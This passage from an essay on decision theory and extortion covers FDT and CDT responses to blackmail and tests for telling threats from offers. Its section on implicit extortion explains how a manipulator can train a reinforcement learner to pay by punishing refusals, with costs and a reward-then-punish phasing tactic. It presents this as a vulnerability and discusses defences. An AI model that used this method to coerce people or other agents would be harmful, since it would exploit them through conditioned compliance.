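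Rewriting itself earlier would not help a CDT agent either, because every rewrite comes after the original code. The agent rewrites itself to influence predictions based on the new program, so it does well in problems that begin after the change but still gives in to anyone whose prediction depends on an older version. Choosing policies instead of actions does not solve this if the agent still judges each policy only by what it causes.

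A UDT or FDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as logically dependent on the computation it is now running, so it refuses without needing to rewrite itself.

| | Evidential | Counterfactual | Retro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| **CDT, choosing policies** | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| **UDT or FDT** | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

### The mechanical blackmail letter

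Yudkowsky and Soares use a simpler version of the virus problem to show how an FDT agent reaches its decision. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program starts, it notifies the agent by letter and the blackmailer cannot stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

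In ordinary blackmail, a victim may hope that the blackmailer will back down, since publishing would hurt the blackmailer too. This blackmailer has given up that option, which makes her threat believable but risky for her. If she weighs gains and losses equally, running the program is worthwhile only when she is more than 99.9% sure that the agent will pay.

CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter pay the $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent compares two settings of what her decision procedure returns when its input is the letter:

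- If it returns "pay", the blackmailer almost certainly runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000.
- If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer almost certainly does not run the program, and the agent loses nothing.

She prefers the second and refuses. To evaluate refusal, she imagines a world in which the letter she is holding never came. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that she is ignoring evidence, since she uses the letter to identify which input her procedure has received and therefore which of its outputs she is now choosing. She also does not want to switch to CDT temporarily and pay, because a decision procedure that switched whenever it received a letter would attract more letters.

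### Predictors that make mistakes

If the blackmailer never makes a mistake, an FDT agent never receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses. She refuses even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

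She pays if the error rate is above 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an example of such a rate, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

Their blackmailer makes mistakes only about refusers. Suppose instead that the researcher in the virus problem is right about any agent with probability *q*, and deploys the virus against every agent expected to pay. The researcher then targets an agent that would pay with probability *q* and an agent that would refuse with probability 1 − *q*. In millions of dollars, paying costs 100*q* on average and refusing costs 150(1 − *q*), so refusing is better when *q* is above 0.6. If the researcher is right 90% of the time, refusing costs $15 million on average and paying costs $90 million. If the researcher does no better than a coin flip, refusing costs $75 million and paying costs $50 million.

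More generally, refusing is better when

(chance that a refuser gets a threat) / (chance that a payer gets one) < demand / damage.

The right-hand side is two thirds for the virus but only one thousandth for the letter, so a small demand backed by a large threat is much harder to refuse. With the amounts in the letter problem, if the blackmailer predicts payers and refusers equally reliably, refusing is the better policy only if those predictions are right more than 99.9% of the time.

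Mistakes also cost the blackmailer money. Suppose the researcher loses $150 million whenever a victim refuses, and weighs gains and losses equally. Deploying the virus is then worthwhile only if the victim is more than 60% likely to pay. If the researcher's predictions are 90% accurate, an agent predicted to pay is that likely to do so only if more than one in seven of all possible targets would pay. If payers are rarer, the researcher does better to threaten nobody.

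### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who knows that the victim has done something that would ruin them if it became public, and who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible. The victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay and calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". People who refuse may rarely receive such threats, but this victim has already received one and can no longer avoid it.

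He also finds the FDT agent's reasoning peculiar. She values refusal because it tends to prevent blackmail, so she favors it on the basis of outcomes in which nobody threatens her and she never refuses anything.

One reader replied that FDT will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough, and that its choice depends on exactly how fallible the blackmailer is. This is correct. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and payers always receive the threat, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one refuser in a million receives it by mistake. But Schwarz answered that such a reliable blackmailer is possible, and one such case is enough for his objection.

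Another reply is that the victim should not be so sure the situation is real. To predict the victim's response, the blackmailer has to consider what the victim would do if threatened, and the victim may be only the hypothetical person the blackmailer is considering. Someone who would refuse is far more likely to be hypothetical than to be facing a real threat. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real, and that no choice of his could make him merely hypothetical.

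The most direct defence of FDT is that its agents lose less on average. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents across a population, because they receive fewer threats. But he prefers to compare how well agents do once they are in a given decision problem, however they got there. By that standard, a CDT agent who receives a threat does far better than an FDT agent who receives the same threat. He admits that he cannot prove his standard is right, and that neither side can win the argument from premises the other accepts.

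Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. This excludes problems in which someone punishes agents just for using FDT. They count blackmail as fair because the blackmailer responds only to whether the agent will pay. Schwarz replies that a CDT agent could call such problems unfair too, since the outcome also depends on something already beyond the agent's control.

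Yudkowsky and Soares also expect critics to say that FDT agents are deluded about what they can control. They answer that CDT agents are in much the same position in a deterministic world. A deterministic CDT agent will take only one act, but it chooses by imagining worlds in which it takes others. An FDT agent likewise imagines worlds in which its decision procedure has different outputs. This reply makes the objection less of a reason to prefer CDT, but it does not show that someone who already faces a threat should refuse.

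Schwarz suggests that changing what the agent wants is another way to get the benefits of refusing. Someone proud or vengeful enough may prefer ruin to giving in, and a CDT agent with those feelings will refuse. In the virus problem, the agent would refuse if it hated giving in at least as much as losing another $50 million. A blackmailer who could predict this would leave it alone. One reader objected that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. The agent also comes to care about something new, which could affect its choices when nobody is threatening it.

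### Refusal as a commitment

The two sides may be answering different questions. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied suggests that FDT and UDT are better understood as theories of how an agent should bind its future self. In his example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs the predictor a little, so it does so only if it foresees that the victim will pay. Schmied points out that everyone agrees a person who could commit beforehand to refusing should do so.

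Nobody can foresee every such situation, so Schmied proposes making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to always do what it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses to pay blackmail, as an FDT agent does. But they can still agree with Schwarz that paying would be the rational act now, and think of refusing as being loyal to their past self. On this view, researchers who study FDT and UDT would be working out exactly what the commitment covers.

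Schmied thinks a person can keep such a commitment, and compares it to deciding at night to get up early and then doing it without wanting to. He tests the idea on a much harsher problem, adapted from one by the philosopher Will MacAskill. An agent chooses between two boxes, and taking the first will only make a mess. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times expected the agent to take the first box, and so put a bomb in the second. The agent can see the bomb. Under FDT, the agent should take the box with the bomb, because an agent who would do so almost always finds that box empty and avoids the mess. Schmied says that only experience could show whether a person could go through with it.

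Philosophers disagree about whether following through in such cases can be rational. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others argue that an agent should first judge ways of deliberating by their benefits, then act on the best one even when doing so goes against the agent's present preferences.

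A reader of Schmied's essay preferred to separate the question of which decision procedure is best to have from the question of which act is rational, as philosophers distinguish the best moral rules from the best individual acts. On this view, the best procedure sometimes produces an irrational act. Schmied replied that FDT's supporters make the stronger claim that refusing is itself the correct act. He agrees with them, and uses the language of commitment mainly to help their critics accept the same choices.

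Retro blackmail is a difficult case for this proposal because a commitment cannot affect a prediction made from an earlier version of the agent. Schmied argues that people hardly need to worry about this, since nobody has modelled their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. The argument is reasonable for people, but the agent in retro blackmail is a program, and the researcher has its original code.

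### What the blackmailer expects

Refusing works in counterfactual, retro and mechanical blackmail because the blackmailer acts only if they expect to be paid. It also works in evidential blackmail, although refusers still receive the message when there is a scandal. The researcher does not cause the loss and makes money only from demands sent to agents expected to pay.

Soares and Fallenstein meet this condition in the virus problems by making the researcher very risk-averse. If the researcher deployed the virus regardless of what the agent would do, refusing would cost $150 million and paying would cost $100 million. An FDT agent that knew this would pay, so a blackmailer has a reason to become someone who makes threats regardless of what the victim will do.

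## What separates a threat from an offer

Refusing is often the best policy against a blackmailer who can foresee it, but an agent that refused every conditional demand could never buy anything, because a shopkeeper also withholds something from anyone who won't pay. To refuse extortion but accept trade, an agent needs a way to tell them apart.

### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann gives this example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

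| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice makes no threat** | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Bob pays** | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| **Bob refuses, Alice presses the button** | $9,500 | $0 |
| **Bob refuses, Alice backs down** | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob believes the threat, he is choosing between $9,000 and nothing. Baumann points out that the payoffs then have the same structure as bargaining over gains from trade. If Alice leaves the button alone, she is $500 better off than if she presses it, and Bob is $10,000 better off. The payment only determines how they share that $10,500. If they split it equally, Bob would pay $4,750.

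An honest trade can have the same payoffs as the button case. Suppose Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, and a week's work together would earn her $500 and him $10,000. She will work with him only if he pays her $1,000 of his earnings. If he agrees, they end with $11,000 and $9,000, and if he refuses, they end with $9,500 and nothing. The cases differ in what Bob would have had if Alice had never approached him, which is $10,000 in the button case and nothing in the work case.

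Baumann's definitions depend on this *default outcome*. In positive-sum trade, the agents change their actions so that both end up better off than the default. In extortion, one agent demands something from another and threatens to make it worse off than the default if it refuses. The extorting agent usually gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Retaliation also harms both sides, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act.

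Bob might be able to retaliate. Suppose he has a button of his own and is certain to press it if Alice presses hers.

| | Cost to Alice | Cost to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's button** | $500 | $10,000 |
| **Bob's button** | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| **Both buttons** | $2,500 | $11,000 |

This is equivalent to a game in which Bob has no button and pressing Alice's button costs her $2,500 and him $11,000, which would put him in debt. Carrying out her threat used to cost Bob 20 times as much as it cost her, and now it costs him only 4.4 times as much. If she always carries out her threat when Bob refuses to pay, threatening him used to be worthwhile when he was more than one third likely to pay. Now he must be more than 71% likely to pay.

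The counterthreat helps Bob only if it discourages Alice from making her threat. If she makes it anyway, he has slightly more to lose by refusing than he would without the counterthreat. For it to discourage her, she has to believe that he would give up another $1,000 to retaliate after losing everything, although Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

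### Five tests

Stuart Armstrong sets two conditions for a threat in his work on extortion. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than either backing down or never having made it. Armstrong calls the threat extortion if carrying it out would also leave the victim worse off than in the default.

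Alice's threat meets all these conditions. People negotiating a trade also threaten to walk away, but that only returns the other party to the default. Armstrong adds that extortion need not be unfair. Many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on the default.

Paul Christiano classifies a demand as extortion if being known to pay makes the agent worse off, and as trade if it makes the agent better off. In the extortion case, Bob ends with $9,000 if Alice expects him to pay, but keeps $10,000 if she expects him to refuse, because she then never threatens him. In the work case, she approaches him only if she expects him to pay, so he gains $9,000 from being someone who pays.

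One critic replied that people always pay because they expect to be better off than if they refused, and that even rain could count as a threat to anyone without an umbrella. Christiano answered that a threatener acts because they expect the victim to respond, whereas rain falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, addresses a similar puzzle in American law. When one party has secured an agreement by threatening to do something lawful, courts sometimes enforce the agreement and sometimes refuse. Elhauge calls a threat *contrived* if the threatened act would not have happened had threats been impossible. If the act would have happened anyway, announcing it is an *uncontrived warning*. Banning such warnings would hurt both parties, because the act would go ahead and they would lose the chance to agree on something better.

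Alice's threat is contrived, because she would never spend $500 on ruining Bob if she couldn't threaten him first. It may not be a bluff, though, because once she has made it she might carry it out to protect her reputation or because backing down would be humiliating.

Thomas Schelling drew an earlier distinction between two kinds of threat in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Someone who threatens to fight if attacked may only be telling the other side what they would want to do anyway. Other threats are to do something the threatener would have no incentive to do, before or after the other side refuses. Such a threat works only if the threatener can commit to carrying it out, or appear committed. Schelling also separated threats from promises. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a summary of his work, explains that a successful threat is never carried out, but a successful promise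 has to be. If Bob gives in, Alice doesn't have to do what she threatened, while a shopkeeper who receives the money must hand over the goods.

Elhauge argues that Schelling's later definition of a warning includes some contrived threats, because it depends on the threatener's incentives just before the threat. Suppose Alice first signs a contract that fines her $600 if Bob refuses to pay and she does not press the button. She now has an incentive to press it if he refuses, so her announcement would count as a warning. Under Elhauge's test it is still a contrived threat, because she would not have signed the contract unless she could threaten Bob.

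Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped most later philosophical work on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* sets out his conditions for coercion. Roughly, a coercer wants someone not to do something and announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive. The other person believes this and holds back partly to avoid the consequence.

But an offer can meet the same conditions, since it also makes one choice less attractive than another. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick therefore compares the result of refusing with a *baseline*, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If refusing leaves the recipient worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat.

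### The same cases under each test

The hamburger and storage-unit cases come from Christiano's critic. In one, a shop says it will withhold a hamburger unless the customer pays $5. In the other, someone will lock a storage unit unless its user pays $60. The critic doesn't say who owns the unit, so the table includes both a stranger and a landlord who is owed rent. In the strike, workers would lose more by stopping work than the few cents they want. In the last case, one person has food and another has water, and both will die unless they trade.

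"Yes" means that the proposal counts as a threat or extortion under that test.

| | Would refusing leave the recipient below the default? | Is it costly to be known to pay? | Is the threat contrived? | Does the threatener lack an incentive to carry it out? | Would refusing leave the recipient below Nozick's baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hamburger** | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Stranger's lock** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
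| **Landlord's lock** | Disputed | No | Only if she cannot re-let the unit | Only if she cannot re-let the unit | No |
| **Costly strike** | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Food for water** | Disputed | Not if the terms are good enough | Only for excessive demands | Only for excessive demands | Yes, if sharing is a duty |

The hamburger is an offer under all five tests, but a small change in the seller's behaviour can make the answer less clear. A lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than normal, yet is only making a worse offer. A reader of the LessWrong essay *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* mentions nineteenth-century railway companies that put uncomfortable benches in third class so that passengers would pay for second. Passengers who refused still got the journey they had paid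 for. But a company that could not sell them an upgrade would have had no reason to make the benches uncomfortable, so Elhauge's question suggests that the discomfort was contrived.

The landlord's lock leaves the tenant worse off if the default is continued access, but not if the default is the rental agreement, which gives access only in return for rent. Christiano's test favours paying, because nobody would rent a unit to someone known not to pay. Elhauge's and Schelling's tests depend on what the landlord would gain from the lock itself. She is giving a warning if she wants the unit back for another tenant, but making a threat if the lock is useful only for pressuring this one.

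Schelling uses a costly strike over a few cents as an example of a threat that the threatener has no incentive to carry out. The threat is also contrived, because the workers would rather work for their present wage than lose money by striking for no purpose. Armstrong's test gives no answer until the two sides agree on the default. The employer may say the default is continued work at the present wage, while the workers may say they owe no work until they accept a wage.

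Christiano's test has a similar difficulty. An employer may face more strikes if it is known to give in to them, but may struggle to hire if it is known never to raise wages. Another reader of the "Blackmail" essay notes that when firefighters strike, the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering the public.

When one person has food and the other has water, being known to trade keeps each alive, but being known to accept any terms invites the other to demand almost everything. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends almost entirely on its terms. Elhauge handles this by judging parts of a demand separately. In one of his examples, a supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents each, but the price of metal then rises. Rivals now sell the same castings for 55 cents, though with months of delay. If the supplier would really stop delivering at 50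 cents, a demand for 55 could be a warning. A demand for 75 is a contrived threat, because a smaller increase would have been enough to keep the supplier delivering.

Similarly, someone with water may be giving a warning if she says she won't part with it for nothing, but she is making a threat if she says she will refuse any deal that leaves her less than nine tenths of the food. Carrying out that threat would kill her too, so it also fails Schelling's test.

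### Disputes over the default

Armstrong thinks disagreement over the default is a main reason people find extortion hard to identify. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviet government thought any country could station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey.

Negotiators can also try to change what counts as the default. One might say that he accepts the terms himself but cannot guarantee that his army will, or that his president is crazy and needs a concession. He presents himself as needing help to prevent harm that his own side would cause.

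Nozick's baseline can be either what people expect to happen or what morality requires. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer by the predictive baseline, because the slave expects a beating anyway, but a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should beat him. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he classes the proposal as a threat.

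In this case, the moral question also differs from the question of which policy benefits the slave. If the owner would continue the beatings without a deal, the slave gains from a policy of accepting such proposals. The answer changes if the owner began the beatings in order to have something to trade. Elhauge's test does not apply if the beating is itself illegal, because the test covers only threats of otherwise lawful acts.

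Other proposed baselines have their own difficulties. Michael Gorr would always use the baseline the recipient prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith watching television, Smith coerces Jones by offering to give it up for a fee. By the same reasoning, a power company coerces its customers when it threatens to cut off those who don't pay, since they would prefer free electricity.

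Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the threatener proposes to leave the victim worse off than the victim ought to be. He also requires that the victim have no reasonable choice except to give in. Applying his test means settling what people owe each other before deciding whether anyone has made a coercive threat.

David Zimmerman considers someone stranded on an island who can survive only by taking a job at a miserable wage. If the employer is preventing her from building a boat, Zimmerman compares the job with what she could have had on the mainland and calls the offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in keeping her on the island, and that the job offer exploits that coercion.

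Replacing the default with a counterfactual does not remove the dispute. Armstrong describes a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a high price. If he caught them by accident and would otherwise have published the pictures, his demand is uncontrived, and the couple may be glad of the chance to pay. But if couples are known to pay, more photographers will wait where they meet, so the same demand may count as extortion under Christiano's test. Elhauge would still forbid the deal because it hides information from others with an interest in it.

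Christiano's test therefore depends on how widely the agent's reputation spreads and how many others would act on it. The agent must also work out what other people would do if they expected it to behave differently. When they predict its behavior from its code, this again raises the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

Baumann suggests asking whether a practice benefits the average person, compared with a world without it. He considers laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If an egoist would not help by default, the threat of punishment is technically extortion. Most people still have reason to support such a law, because they might need help themselves, and Baumann notes that one could even call it a trade.

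A negotiator can sometimes avoid classifying each demand as a threat or an offer. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars when one threatens to raise an unrelated tariff as punishment. If the other country's representatives have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, they can't take up the threat until later. The representatives can still trade concessions on those two goods, but they have to settle the agenda before anyone makes the threat.

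### Doing without a default

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* asks why an agent should consider the default at all. By the time the agent has to choose, the other party has already made the demand, so the default can no longer happen. But without a default to compare against, not blowing up someone's car looks like a gift. The essay suggests that people may just call a situation "blackmail" when they have already judged, by some process they don't understand, that they should not cooperate. If so, the advice never to give in to blackmail doesn't explain the hard part, which is how to make that judgment.

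One reader of the essay tried to improve the definition by proposing that the default is special because the other person has to spend time, money or effort to do anything else. By this standard, leaving a car alone and keeping one's own food are both defaults. Someone else replied with the case of a person who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 not to. The bomber would gain by carrying out the threat, yet the car's owner is still being blackmailed.

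The case is also awkward for Schelling's and Elhauge's tests, since the bomber has an incentive and would act anyway. Another reader pointed out that this gives people a reason to make themselves sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. Elhauge discusses a milder version, in which people work themselves into a rage to make a threat believable. He would treat rage developed for that purpose as contrived. Because courts can rarely tell whether it was, he supports the rule that a party needs an objective reason for the threatened act.

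A third proposal is based only on each side's preferences. In an offer, the proposer would rather not provide the reward but will in return for something. In blackmail, both sides would rather the proposer did not carry out the punishment. The shopkeeper would prefer to keep the hamburger, so the shop is making an offer, and Alice would prefer not to press her button, so she is making a threat. One critic pointed out that this also makes punishing a criminal a form of blackmail, though the reader who suggested the distinction was not sure that was a problem. Another asked how anyone could rank one side's actions separately when their value might depend on what the other side does.

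The essay's author offered a definition closer to UDT. An agent is being blackmailed if it wishes the situation were not happening and the correct response is the one that makes the situation as improbable as possible. Bob's case fits, because a policy of refusing makes Alice less likely to threaten him. A critic objected that the definition also fits some blackmailers. For example, someone who threatens a nuclear war that would kill both sides commits to a terrible act to make a refusal less likely. The author replied that the blackmailer can also choose not to make the threat, and so controls more than the probability of being in that situation. The critic did not find this reply clear.

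Some philosophers also avoid baselines. Joel Feinberg measures how much pressure a proposal puts on the person who receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a very tempting offer could then be coercive, as could a threat to pat someone on the back if that person were terrified of it. An agent using this test might refuse an excellent trade because it counted the trade's appeal as pressure.

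Others ask whether it would be wrong to carry out the threat. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, partly supports this test by comparing two demands for $1,000 to investigate a jewel theft. A private investigator may refuse to work without payment, but a police detective may not. The test works for the hamburger and the stranger's lock, but it does not cover every wrongful threat. A person may be free to reveal a secret or burn the only copy of their own book, yet White thinks it is wrong to threaten either in order to get money or a date.

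According to White, a coercer shifts responsibility onto the victim. If Green threatens to beat up Brown unless Brown stays out of Malibu, Brown has to prevent an assault that Green should not commit anyway. Similarly, Alice makes Bob responsible for whether she destroys his money. This account doesn't require predicting what would have happened without the threat, but the agent must already know who is responsible for what. The two people with food and water could disagree about their responsibilities as easily as about the default.

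## Extorting an agent that learns from rewards

The tests for telling a threat from an offer all apply to a proposal, but an extorter doesn't have to make one. In *Implicit extortion*, Paul Christiano describes a manipulator who makes no threats but does damage whenever the target fails to act as the manipulator wants. The target learns that some choices turn out badly and stops making them.

In his most blatant example, the manipulator requests $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day the target doesn't pay. A person would recognise this as extortion. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which tries actions and repeats the ones that earn high rewards, might only learn that paying earns the highest reward. Other cases are harder to spot. If a company suffers a smear campaign every time it changes its product, it may not be able to tell whether the campaign comes from a manipulator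 or from customers who dislike change.

### Why refusing threats does not help

A UDT agent refuses blackmail because being willing to pay attracts blackmailers. The same is true of implicit extortion, but the agent can only take this into account if it knows that somebody is doing the damage on purpose. If it thinks the damage is just how customers behave, a policy of refusing threats never applies.

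Even a CDT agent has a reason not to look like an easy victim, since manipulators may choose targets by their past behaviour. But Christiano points out that the resulting extortion comes long after the payments that caused it. A standard learning algorithm changes its policy faster than that, so it cannot learn that the payments led to the extortion.

An agent that builds a model of the world and plans with it is no safer from extortion, because its model will correctly predict that refusal leads to damage. Christiano thinks the weakness affects anyone who learns cause and effect by experiment and acts on the results without knowing why they hold. Organisations do this when they drop a practice because it has always gone badly. An agent that refused to learn this way would be at a serious disadvantage, since much of the world is too complicated to learn about any other way.

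### What the attack costs

Once the target has learned to comply, the manipulator has to punish it only when it experiments with refusing. Suppose the manipulator demands $100 a day, the target refuses 10% of the time, and each punishment costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150. Over ten days, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500, for a profit of $400. The target has no reason to change, because paying $100 is better than losing $150.

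A target that experiments less is more profitable to exploit. If it refused only once in a hundred days, the manipulator would collect $9,900 for the same $500.

The manipulator would lose the most at the beginning, when the target rarely complies and the manipulator would have to punish it constantly. Christiano suggests that the manipulator could start with rewards instead, for example by sending the target $20 every time it sends $10. Once the target pays regularly, the manipulator can reduce the reward and phase in the punishment. The target's algorithm responds only to the difference in payoff between paying and not paying, so it treats gaining a reward the same as avoiding a punishment.

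### Possible defences

People have some protection because they can be vindictive, can reason about how giving in will hurt them later, and are often wary of acting on patterns they can't explain. A designer could give a learning algorithm something like vindictiveness by changing what it is rewarded for. But people still have to notice the extortion, and Christiano thinks they often don't. He imagines a social network that subtly reduces the attention users get from others if they don't visit often enough.

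He knows of no simple remedy from decision theory. He recommends working out, case by case, who might manipulate the agent, what they would gain and what power they have over it.

One reader of the essay argued that the problem was the algorithm's not distinguishing agents from the rest of the environment, so that it reasons about water balloons thrown by a boy the same way it reasons about rain from clouds. Christiano doubted that agents need special treatment, and blamed poor decision theory and a lack of foresight. The reader replied that concepts like "agent" and "extortion" may be necessary in practice, because nobody may ever be able to compute what FDT recommends outside toy problems.

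### A strategy that fixes the ratio of the gains

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can extort a learner using only the game's two moves. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

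Their extorter cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. In one of their examples, the probabilities are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. In the table, *a* is the extorter's payoff minus 1 and *b* is the victim's payoff minus 1, so both measure gains over mutual defection. The "change" column is the extorter's next probability of cooperating minus her last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

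| Last round | Payoffs (extorter, victim) | Probability that she cooperates next | Change | *a* − 3*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| **Only she cooperated** | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| **Only the victim cooperated** | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| **Both defected** | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change equals (*a* − 3*b*)/26. Over *n* rounds, the expected changes add up to the difference between her probability of cooperating at the end and at the start, which cannot be more than 1. The expected average of *a* − 3*b* is therefore within 26/*n* of zero. As the game goes on, it approaches zero, and the long-run average scores satisfy

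(extorter's score − 1) = 3 × (victim's score − 1).

This short proof follows *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). Press and Dyson's original proof depends on making a determinant equal zero, so they called the strategies *zero-determinant strategies*. The proof holds however the victim plays. Even if he uses a longer memory or changes his strategy as often as he likes, the extorter will still gain three times as much as he does.

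Suppose the victim always cooperates. If *x* is the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates, then

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/11. The victim earns 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 10/11 and 30/11, as the formula requires.

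This is the best the victim can do. If he cooperates at random in half the rounds, he averages 1.52 and the extorter 2.56. If he always defects, both get 1. Whether this counts as extortion under the earlier definitions depends on the default, since 1.91 is more than he would get from mutual defection but less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

The extorter can choose a ratio other than three, but a higher one gives the victim less reason to cooperate. At ten to one, the best possible scores are about 4.13 for her and 1.31 for him. As the ratio rises further, his best score falls towards 1, the score he could get by always defecting. At a ratio of one, the family includes tit-for-tat.

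### Adapting or holding out

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if he adjusts his strategy to raise his own score without considering his opponent's score or strategy. They simulated such a player making small improvements against an extorter with a ratio of five, in ten versions that differed in how easily he could change each part of his strategy. In all ten, he ended up always cooperating, and scored about 1.59 while the extorter scored about 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but they found no exceptions in a much larger number of runs.

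A player with a "theory of mind" realises that the extorter has a strategy and might change it. He then faces an ultimatum. He can accept a score of 1.91 while she gets 3.73, or he can defect, which lowers both their scores, and hope that she will settle for a lower ratio.

Holding out can work only if the extorter notices and can still change her strategy. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing costs the victim money without changing what she does. A victim who understands the extorter can therefore try to bargain, but he may not get a better result.

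Some zero-determinant strategies let a player fix the opponent's average score anywhere between 1 and 3, although nobody can fix their own score this way. Two players who both know about these strategies could instead agree to set each other's score to 3. Neither could then gain by defecting, and each could punish the other for trying.

### Extortion in evolving populations

An extorter does at least as well as every opponent she meets, but this doesn't ensure that extortion spreads. As extorters become more common, they meet each other more often. If each of two players must gain three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, and both get 1.

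Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players usually copied more successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. When players could choose any strategy that remembers only the previous round, extortion did well only in very small populations. With the payoffs they used, it lost its advantage once there were more than about ten players. A player in a small group can get ahead by lowering the others' payoffs, but in a large group the player's own payoff matters more.

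Extorters still helped cooperation develop. Populations with only defectors and players of "win-stay, lose-shift" were often stuck in mutual defection for long periods. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. Extorters do as well against defectors as defectors do against each other, so extorters could replace defectors by chance. Once defectors were rare, win-stay, lose-shift could take over from the extorters.

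Adami and Hintze also found extortion unstable in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012). They considered extorters that recognise one another by a tag and extort only outsiders, but expected other strategies to soon evolve to counteract this advantage. Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) that evolution favours generous zero-determinant strategies instead. A generous player accepts a larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, so it never earns more than its opponent.

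These results depend on how players change their strategies. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players on a network. Extortion died out when players imitated one another, but under a different updating rule it could survive alongside four other strategies if the temptation to defect was strong enough or some players had many more connections than others.

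Extortion does much better when the extorters and their victims belong to separate populations, because extorters then never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled a host species and the microbes living inside it. When the two evolved at similar rates, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first by adapting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

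The hosts succeeded because they were slow to change. An extorter who has taught a victim to cooperate fully earns 3.73. She could earn 5 by switching to constant defection, but only until the victim stopped cooperating. Christiano gives a similar example with humans and bacteria. When some bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with another. This works like a punishment for developing resistance, and humans can do this because they plan over many generations of bacteria.

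### Extortion against people

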